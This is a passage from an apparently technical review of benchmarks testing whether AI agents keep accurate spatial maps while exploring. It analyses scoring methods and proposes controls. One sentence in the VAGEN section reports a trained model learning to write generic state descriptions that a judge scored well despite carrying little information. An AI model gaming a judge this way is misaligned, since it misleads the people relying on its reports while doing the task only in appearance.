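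Improvements elsewhere must offset such cases. If the reasoner's assumptions about where objects can be are correct, additional evidence can increase its squared error for some objects, but not on average. Many entries can therefore get worse under perfect reasoning, but the average squared error of objects already on the map cannot rise.

The correctness score for the whole map can rise even as the positions on it become less accurate, because the score also rises when the map gains objects. Zhang and colleagues plot this score against the number of steps, and Gemini's keeps rising as it explores, but that does not rule out that its knowledge degrades over time. Suppose that at step 5 a map lists six of 12 objects with a root mean squared error of 1, in a layout of size 4. Its position score is 0.5 × e^(−0.25), or 0.39. At step 15 it lists all 12 with an error of 2, and the score is e^(−0.5),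 or 0.61. The score has gone up by more than half while the typical error has doubled. To find out whether the model is losing what it knew, a researcher has to follow the same objects over time.

### What later models retain

La Malfa and colleagues do follow the same objects from map to map in their evacuation test, which includes three commercial models from 2026. Of the objects each model had listed in the right room in at least one map, Gemini 4 Argon still had 97% in its final map, compared with 85% for GPT-6 Sol and 76% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The buildings and scoring differ from those of *Theory of Space*, so these results do not show how much models have improved since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. But severe loss is not universal, since Gemini 4 Argon entered every room, explored for up to 60 steps and still kept nearly all the objects it had placed correctly.

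La Malfa and colleagues also ran a version in which a program stores the map and the model only sends changes, so an entry stays until the model deletes it. For the seven open models tested on both versions, the final maps contained on average 56% of the objects the models had seen, compared with 29% when the models had to produce the map from the conversation alone. Of the 27-point gap, 15 points were objects that the models never listed correctly in any map, so forgetting does not explain them. The other 12 points were objects that the models had listed correctly but later left out or put in the wrong room.

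The remaining 12 points need not be forgetting, because retention has the same weakness as stability. An object counts as once correct if any of several maps has it right, but it counts as retained only if the final map does. Suppose a model never lists 45% of the objects it sees and has a 76% chance of listing each of the others in any given map, independently of the earlier maps. After five maps, nearly all of those other objects have appeared at least once, and about 76% of them are in the last one. The model would have a retention of about 76% without forgetting anything. These figures match Claude Sonnet 5.5's results. Of the objects it had seen, it listed 55% at least once, and it retained 76% of those.

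The version with the stored map cannot exclude this explanation, because the program stops entries from disappearing for any reason, whether random omission or forgetting. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0, which reduces random variation, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not allow users to set the temperature. In the version without stored notes, 92% of Sonnet's map entries were true, although they covered only 43% of the objects it had seen. Forgetting would produce short, accurate maps like these, and so would a tendency to answer briefly.

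Some evidence suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. Even at a temperature of 0, the open models retained only 65% to 76% of once-correct objects, depending on the type of building. Retention was also lower in larger buildings. If each object had the same chance of appearing in every map, the size of the building would make no difference. However, La Malfa and colleagues turned off reasoning for GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon, so all three might retain more with their usual settings.

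### Measurements that would separate the explanations

A researcher could first plot each object's error against the number of steps since the agent last saw it. Random variation gives a flat line, while both forgetting and drift make the error rise. The plot has to compare entries for the same object, because objects last seen long ago are often near the starting point and were easier to place before the agent moved. La Malfa and colleagues define a similar measure, the share of objects that are still correct one, two and three map requests after their first correct entry. This share drops at the first request and then stays level if omissions are random, but keeps falling if the model is forgetting.

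Asking for many maps from the same history would measure the random variation directly. A researcher could stop the episode at step 5, request a map in each of 20 copies of the conversation, and do the same at step 15. The context must not include earlier maps, because the model could copy from them. If the lamp is in the right cell in 14 of 20 maps at step 5 and 13 of 20 at step 15, there is no significant loss, even though comparing a single map from each step could easily have suggested one. The loss is real if the count drops to 4 and the agent has seen nothing new that bears on the lamp.

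The same copies would provide a stability baseline for each model without any assumption about how often errors tie. A researcher would pick two maps from the same step at random and check how often an entry in one is no worse than in the other. If GPT-5.2 scored 58% on such pairs, anything that happens between turns would account for less than 2 points of instability, since its published score is 56.4%. If it scored 90%, most of the instability would come from what happens between turns. Zhang and colleagues already collect five maps per sample for a different analysis, so this would take little extra work.

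Neither method shows whether a loss comes from the passage of time or from new information interfering with old entries. Adding steps that contain no new information would help separate the two. A researcher could take a fixed log and insert ten or twenty observations of a blank wall after the agent has seen the lamp. The correct belief does not change, so any increase in the average error must come from the added length. Inserting the same steps before the agent first sees the lamp keeps the total length equal but removes the delay. If the error rises in both cases, the model has trouble with long inputs in general. If it rises only when the steps come after the sighting, the model is losing the lamp's position over time. If it rises in neither case but does rise when the agent sees new objects instead of a wall, new updates are corrupting old entries, as Zhang and colleagues propose.

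## Experiments in which the environment changes or contradicts the model

A model that never changed an entry would have perfect stability, which would often work well in a building where nothing moves but would fail once an object moved. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the true layout changes after the agent has explored it and the model has to replace entries that used to be right. They adapted it from the false-belief tests of developmental psychology, in which a child has to work out where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. In the adapted test, the model itself holds the outdated belief.

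### Four objects change after the agent has explored

After the first exploration, the simulator picks four objects and either moves them or turns them to a new heading. The agent keeps the history of its first exploration, explores again and names the changes. Zhang and colleagues score its answers with F1, separately for positions and headings. They also count redundant steps, those the agent takes after it has observed the last changed object. Inertia, explained below, is meant to show how much the old belief still influences the new map.

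| Result | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects identified (F1, %) | 68.0 | 82.5 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Turned objects identified (F1, %) | 14.3 | 23.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Steps in total | 13.06 | 10.29 | 6.92 | 7.79 |
| Redundant steps | 6.20 | 3.23 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Position score, changed objects (%) | 42.9 | 63.1 | 69.7 | 72.9 |
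| Heading score, changed objects (%) | 16.7 | 30.3 | 89.5 | 91.8 |
| Position inertia (%) | 34.7 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| Heading inertia (%) | 68.9 | 51.1 | 5.5 | 7.9 |

With text, both models find nearly every change and stop almost as soon as they have seen the last one, so they can evidently compare new and old observations when both are in words. With images, they find most of the moved objects but very few of the turned ones. If two of the four changes are turns, labeling all 12 objects as turned would give an F1 of 29%, higher than either model achieved.

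The map scores are less alarming than the inertia scores. With images, GPT-5.2's position score for the changed objects is 42.9%, compared with 42.0% for its final map when nothing had changed. Gemini's corresponding scores are 63.1% and 62.5%. If the models had left many objects at their old positions, the scores for changed objects should have been lower. The comparison is rough because the second exploration gives the agent extra views, which could hide a loss. It would be fairer to compare changed and unchanged objects after the same second exploration.

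### How the position score works

For an object that has moved, let b_old be its position on the model's map before the change, b_new its position on the map after the second exploration, and g its new true position. The score uses two arrows that both start at g. One, v = b_old − g, points to the old belief. The other, e = b_new − g, is the error that remains. The score is

s = cos θ · exp(−‖b_new − b_old‖² / 2σ²)

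where θ is the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 if the remaining error points straight towards the old belief, 0 if it points sideways and −1 if it points the opposite way. The second factor shrinks as the entry moves away from its old position. Zhang and colleagues set σ to the model's usual error, measured on unchanged objects when the agent first sees them again.

Suppose the model recorded the chair at (2, 0), the simulator moves the chair to (6, 0), and the model then writes (3, 0). Then v is (−4, 0) and e is (−3, 0), so the cosine is 1. The model's entry has moved by one unit, so with σ = 2 the second factor is exp(−1/8) and the score is 0.88. Leaving the entry at (2, 0) would score 1, and writing (6, 0) would score 0.

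A model with no bias towards the old position should average above zero, rather than about zero as Zhang and colleagues state, because the second factor gives more weight to errors on the old side. If the model misses (6, 0) by one unit, it scores 0.32 at (5, 0) but −0.04 at (7, 0). A model that makes both errors equally often therefore averages 0.14 without any inertia. Three of the four published position scores are at about this level or lower.

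This effect has a limit. If an error is equally likely to point in any direction, its average score is e^(−(a² + d²)/2) · I₁(ad), where a is the size of the error and d is the distance from the new true position to the old belief, both divided by σ, and I₁ is a modified Bessel function. This average never exceeds about 0.22, or 22%. GPT-5.2 scores 34.7% in images, so its errors point towards the old positions more often than evenly spread errors would.

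That does not necessarily mean the model ignored what it saw, because the published definition includes every object that moved, whether or not the agent looked at it again. A model with no new evidence is right to keep its old entry. If the agent missed one moved object in six and the model made evenly spread errors on the rest, the average could reach 35%. The 6.2 redundant steps suggest that the agent usually saw all the changes, but scoring only the objects it saw again would settle the question.

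### Does the heading score measure memory?

GPT-5.2's 68.9% for headings is the highest inertia score. Stanford AI Lab explains it as a failure to overwrite memory "despite directly observing objects in new locations", but that explanation concerns locations, for which the score is 34.7%. The summary on Zhang and colleagues' project page gives a score of about 20%, which matches neither model's heading score in the table above it.

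The heading score is simpler than the position score. An object scores 1 if its heading is the same on the old and new maps, and 0 otherwise. The true heading doesn't affect the score. A model that wrote "north" for every object on both maps would score 100%, even if it had no memory of the first map.

GPT-5.2 reads only 33.5% of headings correctly in images when an object first comes into view. If it read each view independently and spread its errors evenly over the other three headings, the old and new entries would match about 25% of the time, so random misreading cannot explain the observed 68.9%. Either the model's memory influences the second entry, or the model tends to make the same mistake twice. A model that wrote one heading 82% of the time and split the rest evenly among the other three would repeat itself in 68% of cases (0.82² + 3 × 0.06²) without using memory.

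A simple control would separate the two. A researcher could show the new view to a copy of the model with no history, tell it the agent's position and orientation, and ask for the object's heading. If the copy gives the heading from the old map about 69% of the time, memory is not needed to explain the score. If it does so only about 25% of the time, the history raises the score. The copy would have to answer several times per view, because its answers vary.

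The unturned objects provide another check. If their headings also stay the same 69% of the time, turning an object has no effect on what the model writes, and the model probably cannot see the turn. If they stay the same 95% of the time, the model does respond to some of the turns.

Text largely removes the problem of misreading, and heading inertia with text is only 5.5% and 7.9%. *Theory of Code Space* (2026) is a counterpart to *Theory of Space* for agents that explore software instead of rooms, which would also remove vision as a factor. It includes a test of belief revision but so far reports results only for how agents build their maps.

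Keeping an old heading can even be the right decision. Suppose a lamp is known to have faced north before two of the 12 objects were given new headings. The model now reads the lamp as facing east, but its readings are right only 33.5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lamp still faces north is 81%, and the probability that it faces east is only 8%, so keeping "north" is the better choice. But if "north" was based on just one reading of the same quality, east would be slightly more likely, at 31% to 28%. Only 20.2% of the headings in GPT-5.2's final maps were right before the change, so there was little reason to trust them.

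*SpaMEM* (Liao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate misreading from forgetting by varying what the model receives. It tests eight open models in simulated houses where a program adds, moves and removes small objects. The models receive a single view, an exact written record of all earlier states, or only the images in order. When asked which objects were present, InternVL3, one of the better models, had an F1 of 0.36 with a single view, 0.90 with the written record and 0.13 with the series of images.

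The written record practically contains the answer, so the 0.90 mostly shows that the model can read it. About 70% of the drop from 0.90 to 0.13 already appears with a single view, where there is nothing to remember. The rest could come from forgetting or from having to process many images. The single-view question is also narrower, since it covers only the objects on one piece of furniture. These models had trouble without vision too. Even with the written record, none scored above 0.20 out of 1 when asked to list the containers a moved object had been in.

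In Liao and colleagues' results, the models also seem to give a default answer. When asked to name, from images alone, the objects removed in the latest step, all eight models scored between 0.58 and 0.62, although their scores on other tasks differed widely. A model that always answered "none" would get such a score if most steps removed nothing. A similar default could inflate GPT-5.2's heading inertia.

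### Yes-or-no questions before and after an observation

Language models can also disregard information they receive as text. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent that needs a knife may read that there is one on the countertop and then reason that it still has to find one. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such cases from agents trained on expert examples and agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

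They used an answer-probability probe. For each case, they added a yes-or-no question about the neglected fact to the end of the agent's history and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the first word of the reply:

s = ℓ(yes) − ℓ(no)

A model can lean toward "no" on some questions whatever the history contains. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues asked the same question without any history, calculated the same difference, b, and subtracted it to get β = s − b. They then multiplied β by +1 if the true answer was yes and by −1 if it was no, and called the result the True Belief Value. They treat a positive value as a correct belief, a negative value as a wrong one, and the size as a measure of confidence.

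Suppose the question is whether there is a knife on the countertop, and there is. With the history, "yes" scores 4.0 and "no" scores 4.5, so s is −0.5. Without it, they score 2.0 and 3.5, so b is −1.5. β is therefore +1.0, and the True Belief Value is also +1.0, which counts as a correct belief. But if it had to choose between the two words, the model would still answer "no" with a probability of 62%. The value measures how far the history has moved the model's answer, so it can indicate a correct belief even when the model would probably answer wrongly. Subtracting b may also remove useful knowledge, such as the fact that knives are often on countertops.

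Wang and colleagues measured the value at three points: before the agent's last action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. In both kinds of agents, it started near zero, indicating no strong belief, became clearly negative after the action, and rose slightly after the observation but stayed negative. When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns in a follow-up, 95% of the cases still showed the same failure, so a long, crowded context is not the main cause.

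Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia too, but the agent has held the belief for much less time than in the moved-object test. The belief forms when the agent acts, one step before the observation that contradicts it. An agent that goes to the countertop expecting no knife has made a wrong prediction, whereas a model that leaves the chair at (2, 0) after seeing it at (6, 0) has kept a belief that was once true.

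The experiment cannot show how often agents fail to update, because all 100 cases were selected so that the agent's next reasoning step ignored the observation. In a separate check, the probe's answer agreed with the agent's next thought in 96% of cases where the thought implied "no" and in 92% where it implied "yes". Selecting cases in which the next thought is wrong therefore almost guarantees that the probe will also show a wrong belief in the final measurement.

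It also lacks a comparison with cases in which the agent did use the observation. If the agent's expectation was just as wrong before those observations, a wrong expectation alone does not explain why agents ignore what they read. The explanation would be more convincing if the expectation was weaker or mostly right.

### Correcting a belief or adding information

To test whether the wrong belief causes the wrong action, Wang and colleagues added a description of the true state to the end of the history in the same 100 cases. The True Belief Value became positive and the agents succeeded more often. The researchers conclude that the agents could reason well enough and had failed only because they did not update their beliefs.

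However, the description may contain facts that the observation did not, and it also puts the relevant fact at the very end of the input. The probe then tests for a fact that the text has just stated, so a positive value is hardly surprising. Two controls would help to interpret the result. Repeating the observation word for word would make the fact equally prominent without adding information. Adding a true description of equal length that omits the neglected fact would provide new information but leave the belief uncorrected. If this second control also made agents more successful, at least part of the original improvement would not be due to correcting the belief.

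Better actions also do not prove better beliefs. In their grid world, Okcu and colleagues recorded 682 times when the model's preferred action changed, but the correctness of its answers to six questions about the current state changed in only 14 of those cases. The model switched from the best action to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers remained correct in 66 of those cases. The model's actions clearly varied for reasons that its answers did not capture.

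Wang and colleagues also propose a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update, which needs no access to the true state. Before each action, the model writes what it expected to see, compares this with the observation, and writes a short new belief state, which replaces most of the history. The model already has the observation when it writes what it expected, so the estimate is not a true prediction. In a stricter version, the model would write its estimate before seeing the observation.

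The method raised the success rate in all 54 published comparisons. With DeepSeek V3.2, a large model that only received new instructions, the gains ranged from 0.7 percentage points (one extra task out of 140) to 8.0. With two small Qwen models trained to use the method, they ranged from 1.5 to 31.6 points. The largest gain, from 13.7% to 45.3%, came from a three-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school experiments.

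Much of the improvement in the small models may come from the short summary. On ScienceWorld, Wang and colleagues compared their method, Estimate-Verify-Update, with MEM1, which also summarises the history but has no estimate or verification step. MEM1 reached 67.1% on familiar tasks and 64.9% on unfamiliar ones, while Estimate-Verify-Update reached 70.9% and 70.8%. The Estimate-Verify-Update scores are identical to those of the three-billion-parameter model trained with one of the reinforcement-learning methods. Without any summary, that model scored 49.7% and 52.8%. If MEM1 used the same model, the summary accounts for 17.4 of the 21.2 points gained on familiar tasks (the published table lists 10.6 rather than 21.2) and 12.1 of the 18.0 gained on unfamiliar ones.

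With the large model, DeepSeek V3.2, reflecting several times before acting helped less than Estimate-Verify-Update, even though it used slightly more words. The model succeeded in 46.3% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks with repeated reflection and 49.8% with Estimate-Verify-Update, a difference of about five tasks out of 134.

### How a model can overwrite correct entries and keep outdated ones

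Zhang and colleagues report that models both replace correct entries with wrong ones and keep entries they should replace. A single rule could produce both errors. Suppose a model always places an object halfway between its old entry and the latest reading. If a lamp has not moved and its old entry is correct, but the new reading is two units off, the new entry will be one unit off, which looks like overwriting. If a chair has moved four units and the new reading is correct, the new entry will still be two units short, which looks like inertia.

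A good reasoner would mostly ignore a small disagreement that its usual error could explain, and would accept a large one as a sign that the object had moved. To test whether a model instead gives new readings a fixed weight, a researcher could plot how far each entry shifts against how far the new reading disagrees with the old entry. A straight line would support a fixed weight. A good reasoner's entries would barely shift for small disagreements and shift almost all the way to the new reading for large ones.

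Psychologists distinguish retroactive interference, in which new information damages access to older information (as in overwriting), from proactive interference, in which old information gets in the way of new information (as in inertia). *Unable to Forget* (2025) tests models for proactive interference. The model reads a stream of statements such as "The current value of tools is hammer", in which each item's value changes many times, and has to give the latest value. According to the summary in *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy falls towards zero in proportion to the logarithm of the number of outdated values. That paper suggests that the attention mechanism is responsible, because every earlier entry takes part in the calculation and nothing suppresses the outdated ones.

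*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared both kinds of interference in 39 models and found that proactive interference did more damage in every one. A model's resistance to one kind was only weakly related to its resistance to the other. The models tended to answer with an early value when old values interfered with new ones, but mostly failed to retrieve the right value when new ones interfered with old. They expressed no uncertainty in more than 97% of their wrong answers.

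In a spatial test, the old position may appear in the context many times, in earlier sightings and in any earlier maps the model can still read. A single new sighting contradicts all of these. If interference from them causes inertia, inertia should increase with the number of earlier mentions and decrease when the researcher removes the old maps.

The explanations for a kept entry make different predictions:

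| Explanation | A copy with no history sees the new view | The researcher removes the old maps |
|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the object the same way twice | It gives the old heading just as often | No change |
| Earlier entries interfere with the new one | It gives the old heading less often | Inertia falls |
| The agent's last action created a wrong expectation | It gives the old heading less often | Little change |
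| The agent never saw the object again | There is no new view to show | Inertia may fall, because entries go missing |

The probe of Wang and colleagues adds a more specific test of the third explanation: if it is right, the belief should become wrong after the action and before the observation. Losing the old evidence altogether would more likely leave a gap in the map, as it did for GPT-6.1 Terra in *Seeking in Space*, than an outdated entry.

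The text results are evidence against interference as the main cause of the high heading scores. In the text version, the model also keeps the history of the first exploration, with every old heading written out, yet it replaces more than 90% of those headings. Interference could be stronger when the new evidence is a picture, but then the difficulty of reading the picture is part of the explanation.

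GPT-5.2's heading stability of 65.4% in images is also hard to reconcile with a strong memory. An unchanged heading always passes the stability check, so at most 65.4% of the checks can involve one, even though no object had moved. Yet after the simulator turned the objects, 68.9% of the headings were the same as before. If the model's memory can preserve a heading despite a contradictory view, it should also preserve one from one step to the next when nothing contradicts it.

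One possible reason is that the model tends to treat objects as facing the viewer. The heading it writes would then change as the agent walks around a still object, and would repeat when the agent returns to a similar viewpoint, even if the object has turned. Alternatively, the stability score may count objects that temporarily disappear from the map as having worsened, or the model may copy headings from its last map before the change. Photographing the same object from all four sides and asking a model with no history for the object's heading in each photo would test the first explanation.

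## Tests of whether the written map reflects what the model uses

The scores so far compare a model's map with the true layout. They do not show whether the model uses anything like that map when it answers a question or chooses a step. It might answer questions about the chair by rereading the observations in its context, and work out coordinates only when someone asks for them. Zhang and colleagues checked this in three ways. They gave the models the true map, had them write a map before answering, and correlated map scores with task scores.

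### Giving the model the true map

When given the true map in their context, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 95% on the layout questions, in text and in images. After exploring on their own, they averaged between 46.0% and 81.5%. *Seeking in Space* notes that tests of active exploration seldom report both a chance score and a score with perfect information, which makes it hard to separate poor exploration from poor reasoning.

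The result shows that a JSON map holds enough information for the questions and that these two models can use a correct one. It is not evidence that a model's own map is faithful, because a model that kept no map and worked out every answer from the observations could also score 95% when given the true layout. One of the nine question types asks for coordinates, which the model can simply copy, but even if it got all of those right, the other eight types would still average about 94%.

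Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty lies in constructing the map. But a model given the true map doesn't have to explore, read the pictures or combine the views, and the scores from scripted logs help to separate these steps. GPT-5.2 scores 57.1% from the nine-step program's log of images, 38 points below its score with the true map. When the same program explores the text version, GPT-5.2 scores 83.9%, only 11 points below. Most of the shortfall in images therefore seems to come from reading the pictures. With the more thorough text log, GPT-5.2 reaches 90.4%, so having the true map would add only about 5 points.

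A smaller model got no benefit from the true map. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a set of 21,154 questions about scenes photographed from a few viewpoints. A typical question asks what the viewer would see after turning left, when the answer is not visible in the current photo. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, answered 37.8% of a 1,050-question subset correctly from the photos. When the researchers replaced the photos with the true map, which gave the position and orientation of objects and cameras, accuracy fell to 32.0%, about the level of guessing.

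When the model could also reason in words, it scored 41.4% with the true map and 40.5% with the photos, a difference of ten questions. So whether a map format "suffices" depends on the model reading it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro can evidently read one, but the 95% may not hold for the weaker models in the same benchmark.

### Writing the map before the answer

In the second check, the models wrote their own map before answering the questions, and their scores dropped slightly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the map contained all the information the model had, writing it first should not lower the scores. They therefore infer an externalization gap, meaning that the model's internal belief is richer or more accurate than the JSON it writes.

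A slight drop can have other causes. Writing 12 objects in a strict format might leave the model with less capacity for answering the question. The drop could also be chance, since two runs of the same model could easily differ by two points with 2,700 questions per setting and a temperature of 1.

The model may also write an error into its map and then rely on it. Suppose it writes the chair at (1, 0) when the chair is at (2, 0), and is then asked where the chair would appear from the doorway at (0, 3), facing south. If it relies on its map, it will answer "front-slight-left". But the agent has stood in that doorway, so the model could instead look up the observation in its context, which gives the correct answer, "front-left".

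In this case the model does have access to more than it wrote, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but the extra information is in the transcript and need not be part of any internal belief. A summary of a long record usually loses information, so someone who still has the record will often do better using it than using the summary.

Three variations would help to tell these explanations apart:

- The model first writes JSON of the same length that contains no layout, such as a list of the objects' names and the steps at which it saw them. If the score drops just as much, the format is to blame.
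- The model answers from its own map after the researcher has removed the observations. The difference between this score and its usual one measures how much the map leaves out.
- The model answers with the observations and a map in which the researcher has moved one object. If its answers about that object change, the model trusts a written map over the evidence, and commitment is a plausible cause of the drop.

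### Better maps without better answers

Wang, Yin and colleagues also tested the effect of teaching a model to write maps. They fine-tuned the same three-billion-parameter model on true maps and on worked examples of reasoning, then trained the best versions further with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of the 1,050 questions answered correctly.

| What the model writes before its answer | No training | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning |
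|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.8 | 52.7 | – |
| A map | – | 54.3 | – |
| Reasoning in words | 40.5 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| A map, then reasoning | 41.3 | 57.8 | 61.3 |

Combining a map with reasoning scores highest in every column, but most of the improvement does not depend on combining them. Fine-tuning on questions and answers alone adds 15 points, and adding a map to reasoning in words improves the score by about two points at most. Before training, only 7.4% of the model's maps had all the relations between objects right, so the map can hardly have contributed much to the answers.

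A change in the training data greatly improved the maps but barely changed answer accuracy. The training maps list objects in random order in the main experiment and in a fixed spatial order, such as clockwise from the camera, in a second version. With the fixed order, the model that writes only a map before answering produced entirely correct maps 89.0% of the time, up from 45.5%. Its accuracy went from 54.29% to 54.38%, one more correct answer out of 1,050. If the model had been using the map to answer, nearly twice as many correct maps should have raised its accuracy more. Wang, Yin and colleagues suspect that the fixed order gives the model a pattern it can reproduce without understanding the layout.

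The versions that reason after writing the map behave differently:

| Version | Entirely correct maps, random → fixed order (%) | Correct answers, random → fixed order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Map only, fine-tuned | 45.5 → 89.0 | 54.3 → 54.4 |
| Map and reasoning, fine-tuned | 35.3 → 73.8 | 57.8 → 60.8 |
| Map and reasoning, after reinforcement learning | 35.3 → 71.5 | 61.3 → 70.7 |

The fine-tuned version that writes only reasoning and no map scored 55.4% in the first experiment and 53.5% in the second, which suggests that differences of two or three points mean little. The gain of more than nine points after reinforcement learning is too large to dismiss this way, and it is consistent with the model reasoning from its map and benefiting when the map improves. But a clockwise list also hints at what comes into view after a turn, so the model might use the order of the names and ignore the coordinates.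 Shuffling the list after the model writes it and before it reasons would show which of the two it uses.

### The correlation between maps and answers

Zhang and colleagues' third check correlates the correctness of a model's map with its score on the questions, sample by sample. With text, the correlation is 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for Gemini; with images, it is 0.57 and 0.65. In a linear fit, map correctness therefore accounts for 18% and 22% of the variation in task scores with text, and 32% and 42% with images.

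Such correlations can arise even if the model never uses its map. If the agent skips a room, four objects are missing from the map, and the agent also answers questions about them incorrectly. A scene whose objects are hard to recognise also lowers both scores. If one such factor affects the two scores separately, nothing else links them, and the factor's correlation with each score is a, then the scores correlate at a². An a of 0.80 is enough to produce the highest published correlation, and 0.65 the lowest.

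The overlap between the two scores also raises the correlation somewhat, because one question type asks for the same coordinates as the map. Measurement error lowers it. If each sample is one scene, its task score rests on only 27 questions and could be off by up to ten points by chance. The true correlation may therefore be stronger than the published one, but even a stronger correlation would not show why the two scores are related.

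Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not establish causation, and they call the map a conservative signal for diagnosing failures. The evidence is reasonable for that purpose, since a model with a bad map of a scene will probably do worse on questions about it. It is weaker support for the claim that bad maps cause the wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the correlation is higher in images because mapping errors there lead more directly to failures, but a wider spread of scores in images would also raise the correlation.

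Two changes would make the correlation more informative. Calculating it only for models that read a program's log would remove differences in exploration. Calculating it separately for each object would remove differences between scenes, because it would test whether the model fails on the particular objects it has misplaced, which an average over a whole map cannot show.

### Good knowledge and a poor map

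All three checks treat the belief as one map with consistent distances, which the model writes down either well or badly. Even in animals, the evidence for such a map is mixed. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular spot. When experimenters stretched a box by moving its walls, different place cells followed different walls, so the spots shifted relative to one another. Grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations, stretched their pattern by only about half the distance the walls had moved. These results suggest a patchwork of fragments at different scales, some more precise than others, that serves the animal well without being an accurate map.

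A labelled graph is a looser alternative to a unified map. It joins places or objects with links, each with a rough distance and direction. For example, a model may have learned that the lamp is two units east of the chair, the table is two units east of the lamp, and the table is three units east of the chair. It can answer a question about any of these pairs directly from the link, and each answer will be right or nearly right. But no set of coordinates satisfies all three links, so a map has to change at least one of them.

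Errors also add up along a chain of links. If each link is off by about one unit in a random direction, an object four links from the starting point will typically be off by two units on a map centred on that point. The model's error in placing the object relative to its neighbour is only about one unit, but the positional score would record the larger error.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) found that the models they tested on relational reasoning stored relations mainly as links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, rather than placing everything in one coordinate system beforehand. By altering the stored links, they could implant false memories that changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways. If models store the relations between rooms and chairs in the same way, a wrong entry in the written map could come from assembling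 the map on request, and two requests could produce different maps from the same links.

The task scores do not clearly support the idea that GPT-5.2 and Gemini know the links better than the coordinates. If they did, they should score higher when asked for the direction and distance from one object to another than when asked for all coordinates. In the three-room scenes, the coordinate score is higher in all eight comparisons (two models, text or images, own exploration or the program's log). With the program's log of images, for example, GPT-5.2 scores 64.8% on coordinates and 47.3% on pairs. The comparison is not quite fair, because a slightly wrong coordinate earns partial credit, whereas a direction or distance label is either right or wrong. A researcher could correct for this by calculating the pair relations from the model's coordinates and scoring both sets of answers by the same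 rule.

### Whether asking for the map changes the agent

A probe should measure a belief without altering it, but a map left in the conversation becomes part of what the model reads before its next step. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) argue in *Belief-State Engine* that this matters even when the added text contains no new evidence. An ideal agent's action depends only on its belief, so two histories that justify the same belief should lead to the same action. A language model also responds to the wording, length and order of its input, so it may act differently after two such histories.

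Writing can have a large effect when a model is trained to do it. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a three-billion-parameter model on five tasks: two grid puzzles, finding objects in a 3D house, controlling a simulated robot arm, and writing code that reproduces an image. They trained separate versions that had to write different things before each action. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

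| What the model writes before acting | Average of five tasks | 3D house | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Free reasoning | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The current state, then reasoning | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning, then the expected next state | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Describing the current state is the closest equivalent to a map request. It helped in the 3D house, but the version that did this failed completely on the robot arm, where the version that reasoned freely succeeded in about two thirds of cases. Without the robot arm, the two versions have nearly the same average, 0.69 and 0.68. So requiring the agent to write down the state changed what it could do, for better or worse depending on the task.

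The format also had a strong effect. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the model succeeded in 61% of cases when it described the state in ordinary sentences, 49% when it drew the grid in symbols, and 28% when it listed coordinates in a structured format much like the JSON map. On the robot arm, coordinates did slightly better than sentences (0.94 against 0.91), probably because the prompt already listed the objects' positions. These differences are between separately trained models, so we can't infer from them what a single map request would do to GPT-5.2, but they are a reason not to assume the coordinate format is neutral.

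Wang, Zhang and colleagues then rewarded accurate state descriptions during training and changed how the training assigns credit to individual turns. Together, these changes raised the average to 0.82. In some cases the model learned to write generic descriptions that the language model judge scored well but that contained little information about the actual state. A model trained to produce high-scoring maps could learn to do the same, which would make its maps worse evidence of what it knows.

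Agents also write maps without special training. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, the household simulation. A 2024 version of GPT-4o succeeded in 76.1% of tasks when it only reasoned and acted, 82.3% when it wrote a map while acting, and 86.6% when it explored and mapped first. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.6%, 97.2% and 99.6% in the same three conditions. All agents had the same total number of steps, but those that mapped first also had a separate exploration phase and general rules learned on other tasks, so their gains cannot be credited to the map alone.

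Mapping while acting is closer to a repeated probe. In ALFWorld, it improved all 12 models that Liu and colleagues had not fine-tuned, by 0.6 to 13.0 points. A model they had fine-tuned to map before acting lost 1.5 points when it had to do both at once. These maps also record what the agent can do with each object, so some of the benefit may not be spatial. As with Estimate-Verify-Update, the writing is meant to help the agent. The map is also meant to guide the agent in *SpatialScout* (2026), a test of mapping in 3D scenes, where the agent chooses its next viewpoint partly on the basis of its current map.

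If the map requests in *Theory of Space* stayed in the conversation, they probably changed how the agents explored, and may have made them better at it. Running the same 100 scenes with and without the requests would settle this. The comparison should cover the number of steps and the share of the scene observed, as well as the final answers.

### Predicting the wrong answers

A stronger test would check whether the errors in a model's map predict the particular errors in its answers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) does this with maps decoded from a model's activations. It counts the actions that are wrong in the real grid but would be right if the decoded map were true. Actions that are right in both are weak evidence that the model uses the decoded map, because any reasonably accurate map would predict them.

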